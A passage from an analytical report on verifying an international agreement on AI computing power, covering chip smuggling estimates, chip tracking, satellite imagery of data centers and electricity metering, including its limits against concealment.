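The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and the evidence for that assumption is thin. Epoch based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent. Other researchers have reached similar totals, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the estimates are not fully independent. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, starting from a 2024 estimate by Grunewald and Fist of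 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch also drew on that 2024 estimate for the dealer half of its model.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip supply chain, gives a higher figure. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is enough power for 1.5 million H100s at about a kilowatt each. They compare factory output with the chips installed outside China and have consistently found a surplus. This surplus could also include chips in warehouses or waiting for a power connection, so it doesn't measure smuggling directly.

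Customs records provide another check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such gaps can have innocent explanations. According to Nanos and colleagues, China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending because China records where a machine was made, while Taiwan records where it went next. The customs category also mixes AI servers with ordinary ones, but Nanos and colleagues infer that many are AI servers because the units from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000.

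Epoch's databases are consistent with smuggling on this scale. Its customs study estimates that about 10 percent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is in China, including chips made there, whereas its ownership data attribute just over 5 percent to Chinese companies. The studies cover different periods, and the first counts chips by location and the second by owner. Still, adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the 1.12 million in the ownership data would raise China's share to about 9 percent.

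Inspectors could not rely on having evidence this good. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of chips that the United States has restricted, so importers have had little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, and dealers have advertised openly enough for reporters to find them. If China had signed an agreement and was secretly breaking it, both sources would probably disappear.

#### Supermicro

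The largest alleged scheme involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors have charged several of its employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch converts this into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, so Epoch's model uses a range from half to all of the $2.5 billion for the amount that arrived.

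The records listed a buyer for every server, but prosecutors say the buyer had no capacity to store or use so many. A monitor could have spotted the mismatch without a site visit by comparing each customer's purchases with its floor space and electricity supply. The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to this buyer long before the indictment made the allegations public.

#### Megaspeed

The count of Megaspeed's chips is still in dispute. Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. According to press reports that Epoch quotes, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's catalog of the equipment at Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000. Megaspeed started with no stock, so about 50,000 GPUs, or 37 percent of the imports, are unaccounted for. Epoch estimates that these amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents,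 enough to fill eleven sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

The subtraction doesn't show where the chips are. Some could have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia had not cataloged. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The Commerce Department added it and six other companies to its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, according to Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that it did not say any had occurred. A criminal investigation was continuing that month, according to a New York Times report cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist*. So a year after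 the period in question, it is still not publicly known what happened to the 50,000 GPUs.

Ownership is murky too. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of Megaspeed owners who may have ties to China.

Nvidia, which supplied the chips at Megaspeed's sites, also counted them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* mentions reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. In another case, a smuggler's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch still lists the order's 2,400 chips as diverted. An agreement would need chips to be counted by people who do not profit from the sales and who return to a site after the first visit.

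Governments have already tried to close this route. In March 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship", according to Malaysia's trade minister (Fortune, 2025). Nanos and colleagues still find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026.

### Chips sold before an agreement

A material balance has to start from a count of existing stock, and nobody has a reliable one for AI chips, mainly because owners have had no general duty to report where their chips are. Epoch's sales estimates also leave out the early years, beginning in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. This matters little, since sales have grown so fast that recent chips dominate the total.

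Suppose a server left the assembler in 2024 and went to a distributor, then to a small cloud company that later sold its equipment. To find it now, a monitor would have to reconstruct each sale from private records, perhaps in three countries, and would lose track of every later owner if one invoice were missing.

The monitor can record a new chip's serial number at the packaging plant, before anyone has bought it. If each transfer needs approval, as in the draft treaty, the monitor knows in advance where and when the chip should arrive. If it doesn't arrive, only the shipper and the buyer need questioning. The parties can also withhold further deliveries until the buyer accounts for the missing chip, but this gives them no leverage over someone who bought chips three years ago and needs no more.

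Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that there is no particular cluster size at which tracking new chips stops working, although stealing enough chips in transit becomes easier as the number needed falls. Even if monitors had lost track of only one in every thousand new chips during 2026, they would have missed about 33,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three sites of 10,000 each.

Delaying tracking makes the opening stock much harder to establish. By the extrapolation above, factories shipped more computing power in the first nine months of 2026 than in all previous years combined. The same growth would help an agreement once tracking began. If tracking started in January 2027 and sales kept growing at the same rate, tracked chips would make up about 60 percent of the world's computing power by the end of that year.

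A million unaccounted-for H100-equivalents from 2025 would make up less than 1 percent of the stock by the end of 2027, but they would still pose a risk because they could perform as many calculations as before. AI hardware generally lasts several years, though Epoch notes that the exact figure is controversial. Until the old chips wear out, the parties would need another way to look for them.

### Chips made in China

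Counting chips in Taiwan cannot cover those that China makes for itself. Huawei designs the Ascend series, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces processors for it without extreme-ultraviolet machines, so a list of those machines would not reveal SMIC's output either. According to Epoch, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed.

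Voronoi puts Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 132,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 percent of the world's total. Epoch AI notes that chip companies do not consistently disclose their exact sales, and that most of its own estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. With that margin, Huawei's true figure could be anywhere from 88,000 to 198,000. That range of 110,000 is small relative to the world total, but very large for an agreement with China, because it would fill eleven sites of 10,000 from a single quarter's production.

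Chinese AI chip production has relied partly on the main supply chain, so monitors could count some of its parts there. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, by WireScreen, a company that sells supply-chain data, describes how processor dies made by TSMC ended up in Ascend chips. It also recounts SemiAnalysis's finding that a packager attached banned Samsung memory to a cheap logic die with weak solder, which buyers in China could melt to recover the memory. This trade would have been difficult to conceal if monitors had counted memory stacks at the three main producers and followed each one to a working AI chip.

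A count based on foreign memory sales would start after Huawei had reportedly stockpiled millions of stacks in China. At eight stacks per chip, each million is enough for 125,000 chips. As Chinese companies make more of their own memory, foreign sales records will also be less useful for estimating how many chips they can build.

Forecasts differ widely on how quickly China's chip output will grow. Rhodium Group projects that if the United States strictly enforces its export controls, American computing capacity in 2030 will be 17 times what Chinese firms can use if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows quickly. An agreement signed now would have to last through a period in which Chinese-made chips, the least visible part of the supply, might become one of the largest parts.

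To count Chinese-made chips fully, monitors would need access to SMIC's factories and to the Chinese plants that make memory and package chips. They would need records of wafer starts, test results and packaging, as they would in Taiwan. Beijing would presumably demand equivalent access for chips made for American companies. Without access to the Chinese plants, outsiders have to look for Chinese chips where their owners install them. Epoch did this for Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and estimated that it had 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world.

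## What do satellite images show about a data center?

Most of the equipment that powers and cools a data center's chips stands outside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts recognize AI data centers by this equipment and, because the chips themselves are hidden inside, use it to estimate how many a site could run. They don't need permission from the state they are observing, so they could check declared sites in China even if it never let inspectors into its chip factories.

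### Recognizing an AI data center

Most satellite images are electro-optical, meaning they record reflected sunlight as a camera does. Their resolution is the length of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images at 10 meters. Commercial images sharp enough to show equipment cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At $1,000 an image, a weekly picture of 100 sites would cost about $5 million a year, which is a lot for a research group but very little for a government.

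From above, a data hall looks much like a warehouse, since both are large buildings with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. A building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

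| Feature | How it looks from above | Resolution needed | What can mislead the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, new roads, large roofs | Changes in color and outline between dates | 10 m | Any large building project looks similar |
| Substation | Gray lot with metal frames and boxy transformers | 50 cm | It may serve a neighbor; in China and the UAE it may be indoors |
| Gas turbines | Large units in rows, with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm | The power plant may be elsewhere |
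| Backup generators | Thin rectangles in rows, without fans | 50 cm | Their capacity may be well below the site's peak demand |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | 50 cm | Air-cooled condensers look similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 cm or finer | Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors |

The Federation drew most of these rules of thumb from American sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and designs vary between companies and countries. Even at that size, some standard Amazon halls have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI notes that one such hall can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

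### Watching a site go up

Images are most informative during construction, before the roof hides the interior. An analyst can follow a site through land clearing, foundations, steel framing, roofing and wall panels, then the arrival of cooling equipment and substations. The foundations sometimes show where the rows of computers will stand. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so a state that watched for new construction would often have a year or more to ask questions before any chips arrived.

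The Federation of American Scientists tested this approach on a data center that the Emirati company Khazna was building in Ajman. In October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a site with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth, which confirms that work had begun. A sharper image from May, five months before the announcement, already shows fenced construction yards there.

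The next announcement was less accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but the foundations were still unfinished in an image from April 3, and the frame was only nearing completion on August 22. Khazna had originally promised a working data center by the third quarter of 2025. In April it gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase, which fits the images much better.

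Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", and no image could show which chips the halls would hold. But anyone could repeat the comparison of dates, and it would also work on a construction schedule that a state declared to its treaty partners.

Predicting when a site will be finished is harder than describing its current state. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that xAI's Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. By late November 2026, Epoch AI's estimate was 1.1 million.

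### From fans to megawatts to chips

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove it. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group often has little direct information about a site's power, so it infers the power from the cooling.

Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling and counts the units. It then estimates each unit's capacity from features such as its footprint and the number and diameter of its fans, using a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of products. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute,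 which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

A site's cooling capacity lies somewhere between the peak power of its computers (its IT power) and the peak power of the whole facility, because power supplies and lights also produce heat. For a large cloud company, Epoch AI usually assumes that the whole facility needs 1.2 times the IT power. The Omaha building's IT power would then be between 175 and 210 megawatts.

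To estimate the number of chips from a site's power, the analyst has to know or guess the type of chip. Suppose a chip is rated at 1,000 watts. For servers not built around Nvidia chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rating by 1.74 to cover the processors, memory and networking around it, so each chip needs 1.74 kilowatts. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 57,000 of them. If each performs like two H100s, the site has about 115,000 H100-equivalents.

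Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. This is reasonable for Google or Microsoft, whose purchases are fairly well known. It would work badly for a state breaking an agreement, because the chips at a secret site might be smuggled or come from a factory that outsiders cannot monitor.

#### How large the errors are

According to product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI has seen smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, the model's predictions were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the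 model using the same reference data, so the errors at unfamiliar sites could be larger. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time.

That margin is wide for an arms control agreement. If an analyst estimates 100 megawatts from the cooling equipment, the true figure could easily be between 71 and 140. With the mix of chips at Colossus 2, that equals about 84,000 to 165,000 H100-equivalents. A state could add 10,000 H100-equivalents to such a site without contradicting the images.

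Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can produce a much larger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, and the analysts noticed the mistake only because the estimate was implausible for a building of that size. They might have missed a smaller error of the same kind.

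Other sources can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power each building needs, based on evidence including the cooling, the chips and direct reports of power capacity. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. In China, outsiders would have fewer permits and company statements to compare.

#### Colossus in Memphis

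The Federation's second case shows how much a capacity estimate can depend on such documents. At xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, the Federation identified three substations in an image from October 2025. The local utility had already published a marked-up satellite image that gave the capacity of one as 8 megawatts and of another as 150. The third was about the same size as the 150-megawatt one, so the Federation inferred a similar capacity. A utility announcement of a new substation for an additional 150 megawatts supports this inference.

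Epoch AI's cooling model gave roughly 200 to 500 megawatts for the site, whose published capacity is 300 megawatts. The site uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and images cannot show how fast their fans turn, which affects how much heat they remove.

Counting the gas turbines was easier. xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra ones after residents complained. It later received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and the October satellite image shows 12. The Federation argues that satellite images could also have exposed the violation. This matters because a foreign government can bar airplanes from its airspace but cannot stop satellites from passing overhead.

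### Finding a site that nobody has listed

Khazna had announced the Ajman site and Colossus was famous, so neither case tested whether analysts could find a data center they didn't already know about. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that they could, even for very large sites, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize without a lead.

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. After *The New York Times* reported Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The analysts find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio.

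Using public sources, the small group behind the database roughly tripled its coverage in a year, while the world's stock of chips was also growing fast. In November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, the figure that Koopmanschap and Barten used. By late November 2026, it had 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. On December 3, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent.

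The remaining half is probably harder to find. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where local governments publish permits and reporters write about construction. Epoch AI also warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power. An intelligence service has better images and more analysts, but it would have to search a country whose government controls the permits and the press.

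#### Clymer's classifier

A computer program could scan a whole country for data centers without waiting for leads. Joshua Clymer published one such program, *Data Center Classifier*, in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). They acknowledge that this test is the only basis for their estimate that satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

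Four small sites are too few to support a general conclusion. A program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the sample contained, so the program's perfect score on them is hard to interpret. If there were ten, a program that missed a quarter of large data centers would still have had about a 6 percent chance of finding all ten. The largest site the program missed had 3.2 megawatts, so the test gives no information about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

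A usable program would also need very few false alarms, because data centers are rare. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand in a country with five million commercial buildings, analysts would have to examine about 5,000 buildings that are not data centers.

Cooling equipment provides the better argument for a limit somewhere near 10 megawatts. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data center fits in about 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US survey data showing that only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings. An array of towers beside a small building therefore stands out.

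At 1 megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s, a data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a hotel. At 100 kilowatts, it fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Sharper images wouldn't help much at that size because the equipment is the same.

More efficient chips also make a site of a given power more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the Omaha site will have about 2,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power in late 2028. A 10-megawatt site with that equipment would hold 23,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as Koopmanschap and Barten assume. All of these estimates are for owners who do not try to hide the cooling.

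### Heat and exhaust

An ordinary image can show that a data center is finished, but not whether it is running. Cars in the parking lot suggest only that staff are there. Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that surfaces give off, so they might show which chillers and transformers are working.

Until recently, most thermal satellite images were too coarse to show a data center in any detail. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives the resolution of Landsat-8's thermal images as 100 meters, so a 10-megawatt data center would fill a fifth of a pixel. SatVu's HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 meters, so the same building would fill about 160 pixels. The satellite was in commercial operation by the end of June, according to *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*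 (SatNews, 2026).

Most of the evidence that thermal images this sharp can reveal activity comes from SatVu, the company that sells them. SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-meter thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and reported that it clearly showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. SatVu did not compare the image with the mine's electricity records, so outsiders cannot tell how often such a reading would be wrong.

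Independent research suggests caution about relying on coarser thermal data. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes a study of 13 years of satellite data on 12 data centers near Tokyo. After the centers opened, the daytime ground temperature at the sites fell by about 2°C because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they had replaced. Warming was minimal at night, when the servers' heat should have been easiest to see. An earlier study had reported average warming of about 2°C around data centers, reaching as far as 10 kilometers away. According to the new study's calculations, such large regional increases would require 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release.

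The researchers were measuring how much the land warmed, not looking for hot chillers, so their result doesn't rule out what SatVu describes. But it does mean an inspectorate should not expect a data center to show up as a warm patch on a regional map. HotSat-2 also works at shorter infrared wavelengths than the sensors scientists use to measure absolute sea-surface temperatures. It may show that one chiller is hotter than the next, but converting that difference into megawatts would probably be much harder.

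Exhaust gases have provided stronger evidence of activity, at least at one site. Colossus 2 gets electricity from a gas power plant about 1.5 kilometers away, across the state line in Mississippi. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) looked for the plant's pollution in data from TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States every hour. Each pixel covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometers. To bring out a faint plume, they rotated the images so that the wind always blew in the same direction and averaged them over two weeks. They also subtracted the pollution that Memphis had produced before the turbines arrived.

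The plume first appeared in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, and averaged 870 kilograms an hour after February 2026. Emissions rose later than the number of installed turbines, which suggests that only some of them were running at first. Outsiders could therefore tell roughly when the plant started up and how its use grew, without the company's help. The researchers had calibrated the method against smokestack monitors at seven American power plants, while SatVu's image has had no such check.

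The method worked because the plant was unusually dirty. It emitted about 19 times what its permit for 41 permanent turbines implied, and most of the turbines had no catalytic filters. Gauld and colleagues would have detected nothing at the permitted level. A state could defeat the method by installing the filters or connecting the site to the grid. Outsiders would then need electricity records.

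Clouds block ordinary and thermal images, and the exhaust method uses only images taken under mostly clear skies. Radar satellites send out their own microwave pulses, so they work at night and through cloud and can track construction in rainy regions. Like ordinary and thermal images, radar images don't show the inside of a building.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. The images also do not show what the chips are used for. Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses a site, because AI companies rent computing power under secret contracts.

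Epoch AI's own figures show how much a site's computing power depends on the type of chip. The largest known AI data center by power is Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts, but its estimated computing power is 1.1 million H100-equivalents, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle. An analyst who used cooling equipment to rank the two sites by computing power would put them in the wrong order. At Omaha, IT power is projected to rise by two-thirds between September 2026 and late 2028, and computing power more than fourfold, mostly because newer chips do more with each watt. A state could make much of that upgrade indoors, where satellites would not see it.

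The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellite images cannot show chips, but says they still provide an independent check on construction and visible infrastructure, and a broad estimate of capacity. Heim and Pilz are right that an image cannot replace a chip count, but it can still contradict a false one, as the Federation argues.

Images are more useful once a state has declared the type and number of its chips, which the analyst would otherwise have to guess. Suppose a state declares 20,000 H100s at a site, which would need about 20 megawatts. If images show seven cooling towers like those in Omaha, the site can remove about ten times as much heat as the declared chips produce. An error in the cooling model could not plausibly explain that difference, though a planned expansion might. If the images show cooling for 25 megawatts, the declaration could be accurate or could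 leave out several thousand chips, and someone would have to go inside and count the chips to find out.

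## What does electricity use reveal?

Electricity use shows how much power a site actually draws, unlike cooling equipment, which shows how much heat the site could remove whether or not its chips are running. A chip uses a little energy each time its transistors switch, so it cannot calculate without power.

States could search electricity records for large undeclared customers, or put meters on declared sites to confirm whether the chips there were running, running less, or off. Both uses require converting megawatts to a number of chips.

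### From megawatts to chips

Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, allows 1 kilowatt per chip. The chip uses up to 700 watts, and the rest covers its share of the server. This allowance is somewhat low, since Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for the other computing equipment in the building, for a total IT power of 1.45 kilowatts per chip, or 14.5 megawatts for 10,000. Cooling and electrical losses typically add 20 to 40 percent to that, so the whole facility needs a supply of about 17 to 20 megawatts.

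A meter would usually show less than that. Epoch AI estimates that data centers draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because chips sit idle and equipment needs maintenance. The average reading for 10,000 H100s would then be about 10 to 16 megawatts.

Colossus 2 has newer chips, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) identifies as Nvidia B200s and B300s. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the site's IT power at 946 megawatts in early November, but Epoch has since raised the estimate to 1,246 megawatts, which makes the site the largest known by power as well as by compute. A B200 in this kind of server uses up to 1,200 watts, or 2.09 kilowatts after multiplying by Epoch's factor of 1.74 for the surrounding equipment. At that rate, 1,246 megawatts could run about 596,000 B200s. Each performs about 2.5 times as many operations a second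 as an H100, so together they equal 1.49 million H100s. Epoch's own estimate is 1.475 million. Cleanview, which tracks data centers and their power supplies, puts the number of chips at roughly 550,000.

The table compares Colossus 2 with three other sites. The figures for the Atlanta site come from Epoch AI and are republished by Globaia. The figures for Huawei's site come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

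| Site | Chips | H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power | IT power for 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 480 | 21 MW |
| xAI, Atlanta | Mostly H100 | 660 | 15 MW |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | B200 and B300 | 1,180 | 8.5 MW |
| Google, Omaha (projected, late 2028) | Newer chips | 2,300 | 4.3 MW |

Each new generation of leading chips provides more compute for the same amount of power. A 10-megawatt limit would allow 6,600 H100-equivalents with the chips at the Atlanta site and 11,800 with those at Colossus 2. A hidden cluster with a given amount of compute also needs less electricity, so it becomes harder to notice in electricity records.

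An analyst who assumed Horinger used the same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its computing power by a factor of about two and a half. Epoch expects the site's compute per megawatt to fall slightly by early 2028, so newer buildings do not always hold more efficient chips.

### Searching for a steady load

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity during the day than at night. A data center runs around the clock, so its load is high and nearly constant. An analyst with a utility's customer records could list every customer with such a load except the declared data centers.

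The difficulty is how many other customers remain. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate this using Pilz and Heim's 2023 survey of the data center industry.

| Continuous load | Data centers worldwide at or above it | Other customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and campuses |
| 1 MW | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
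| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

The range for 10 megawatts is a 70 percent confidence interval. Pilz and Heim thought it was probably an undercount because they lacked data on many Chinese sites and on data centers that companies run for themselves. The estimate is also three years old, and the industry has grown quickly since.

Even so, a search at 10 megawatts looks manageable. A country might have a few hundred or a few thousand customers drawing that much power, and analysts could rule out many of them with a satellite image, since a smelter or a paper mill doesn't look like a data center. At 0.1 megawatts, there would be far too many customers to check.

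Cryptocurrency mines are the most troublesome look-alikes for AI data centers. They are also buildings full of computers that run day and night, with large fans and substations outside. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, and the largest reach 500. If a state hid AI chips in a former mine, the site's electricity use and appearance from above would change little, so an inspector would have to look inside to find them.

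Electricity records are most useful alongside satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the two kinds of evidence are independent, so a power draw of 10 megawatts all night may still reveal that a building that looks like a warehouse from above is something else.

### When the records are missing

All of this assumes that the government lets outsiders read the utility's records and has not had them falsified. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the other side could obtain grid data through espionage, but they expect such coarse measurements to reveal only large violations.

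National totals are easier to get, and Wasil and colleagues note that economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to test whether the growth figures were exaggerated. But the totals would be useless for finding one site, because a 10-megawatt data center running all year uses about 0.09 terawatt-hours, less than a hundred-thousandth of China's annual total of roughly 10,000.

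An owner can also avoid the utility by generating power on site. The owner of Colossus 2 did so openly. According to Cleanview, the gas turbines across the state line were the data center's only source of power in May 2026. A search of the Memphis utility's customers for large loads would therefore have missed the largest known AI data center in the world. The turbines still revealed it, because satellites could photograph them and measure their exhaust.

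Wasil and colleagues mention placing a data center inside a power plant, so that its electricity never passes through a customer's meter. A smaller site would be easier to hide this way. Coal plants commonly use 5 percent or more of their output to run their own pumps and fans. At a 1,000-megawatt plant, that is at least 50 megawatts, so a data center drawing another 10 might be mistaken for inefficiency. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a relatively simple form of concealment at any scale, and warn that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generators could make off-grid power look normal.

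Searching utility records is therefore least effective in the countries where it matters most. It should work better in third countries whose governments want to find smuggled chips and can require utilities to help.

### Metering a declared site

At a declared site, inspectors already know what the building is for and can install their own meter. The easiest claim to confirm is that the chips are off. Suppose a 10-megawatt hall is supposed to be shut down and the meter reads 50 kilowatts, which the operator attributes to lighting and security. Even if all 50 kilowatts secretly went to B200s, that would run only about 24 of them, or 60 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would also have to meter or disconnect the backup generators and batteries, because a meter on the grid connection would not register power from either.

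Idle chips are harder to judge because they still draw power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an Nvidia A100 with no declared work running drew 63 to 96 watts, about a sixth to a quarter of its maximum. The reading depended on how recently the chip had been busy. Switching the chips off removes this uncertainty.

A reduction in power use is even harder to interpret. Chips need less voltage at lower speeds, so they use less energy per operation, and an operator who halves a site's power use may reduce its calculations by less than half. The type of arithmetic affects energy per operation even more. In the A100 tests, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because numbers with fewer digits take less energy to multiply.

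#### How much work an energy reading leaves open

Wasil and colleagues expected that a reasonably accurate energy measurement could be converted into an approximate FLOP count. This may work if the operator is honest, but Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far a dishonest operator could exploit the conversion.

In their model, the operator declares some work, and inspectors confirm by other means that this work really ran and in which number format. The meter gives the total energy. Inspectors can object only if the total is higher than the declared work could possibly have needed, so a cheater does the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the savings on hidden work:

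*hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation*

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

On the A100, a declared operation in a 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. A hidden operation used as little as 0.51 picojoules, in an 8-bit format. A cheater could therefore save up to 1.09 picojoules on each declared operation, enough for two hidden ones. In the worst case, with declared work filling 42 percent of the chip's capacity, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

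This bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the cheater gets every advantage at once, and because the hidden operations that used the least energy were multiplications by zero, which accomplish nothing. But Kimpson and colleagues also built two actual runs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with extra 8-bit arithmetic, and the second hid 41% of the chip's capacity.

The bound falls to 0.059 if inspectors re-run the declared work to learn how much energy it uses, know the chip's clock speed, and can assume that any hidden work resembles the computations of a real AI model on a warm chip. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1 even if they re-run the work. Nobody yet has a deployable way to read the clock speed without trusting the operator. The measurements also come from the built-in energy counters of single chips, and it is not yet known how the bound changes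 for a whole building.

A meter can show that a site is off or that its power use has fallen, but not that a busy site did only the work its operator declared.

### Can a power trace distinguish training from inference?

Moment-to-moment changes in power use contain information that the total does not. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and repeat. Power drops by around 30 percent during each exchange, roughly once a second. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times. An ordinary utility record with one reading every 15 minutes or every hour would not show this rhythm.

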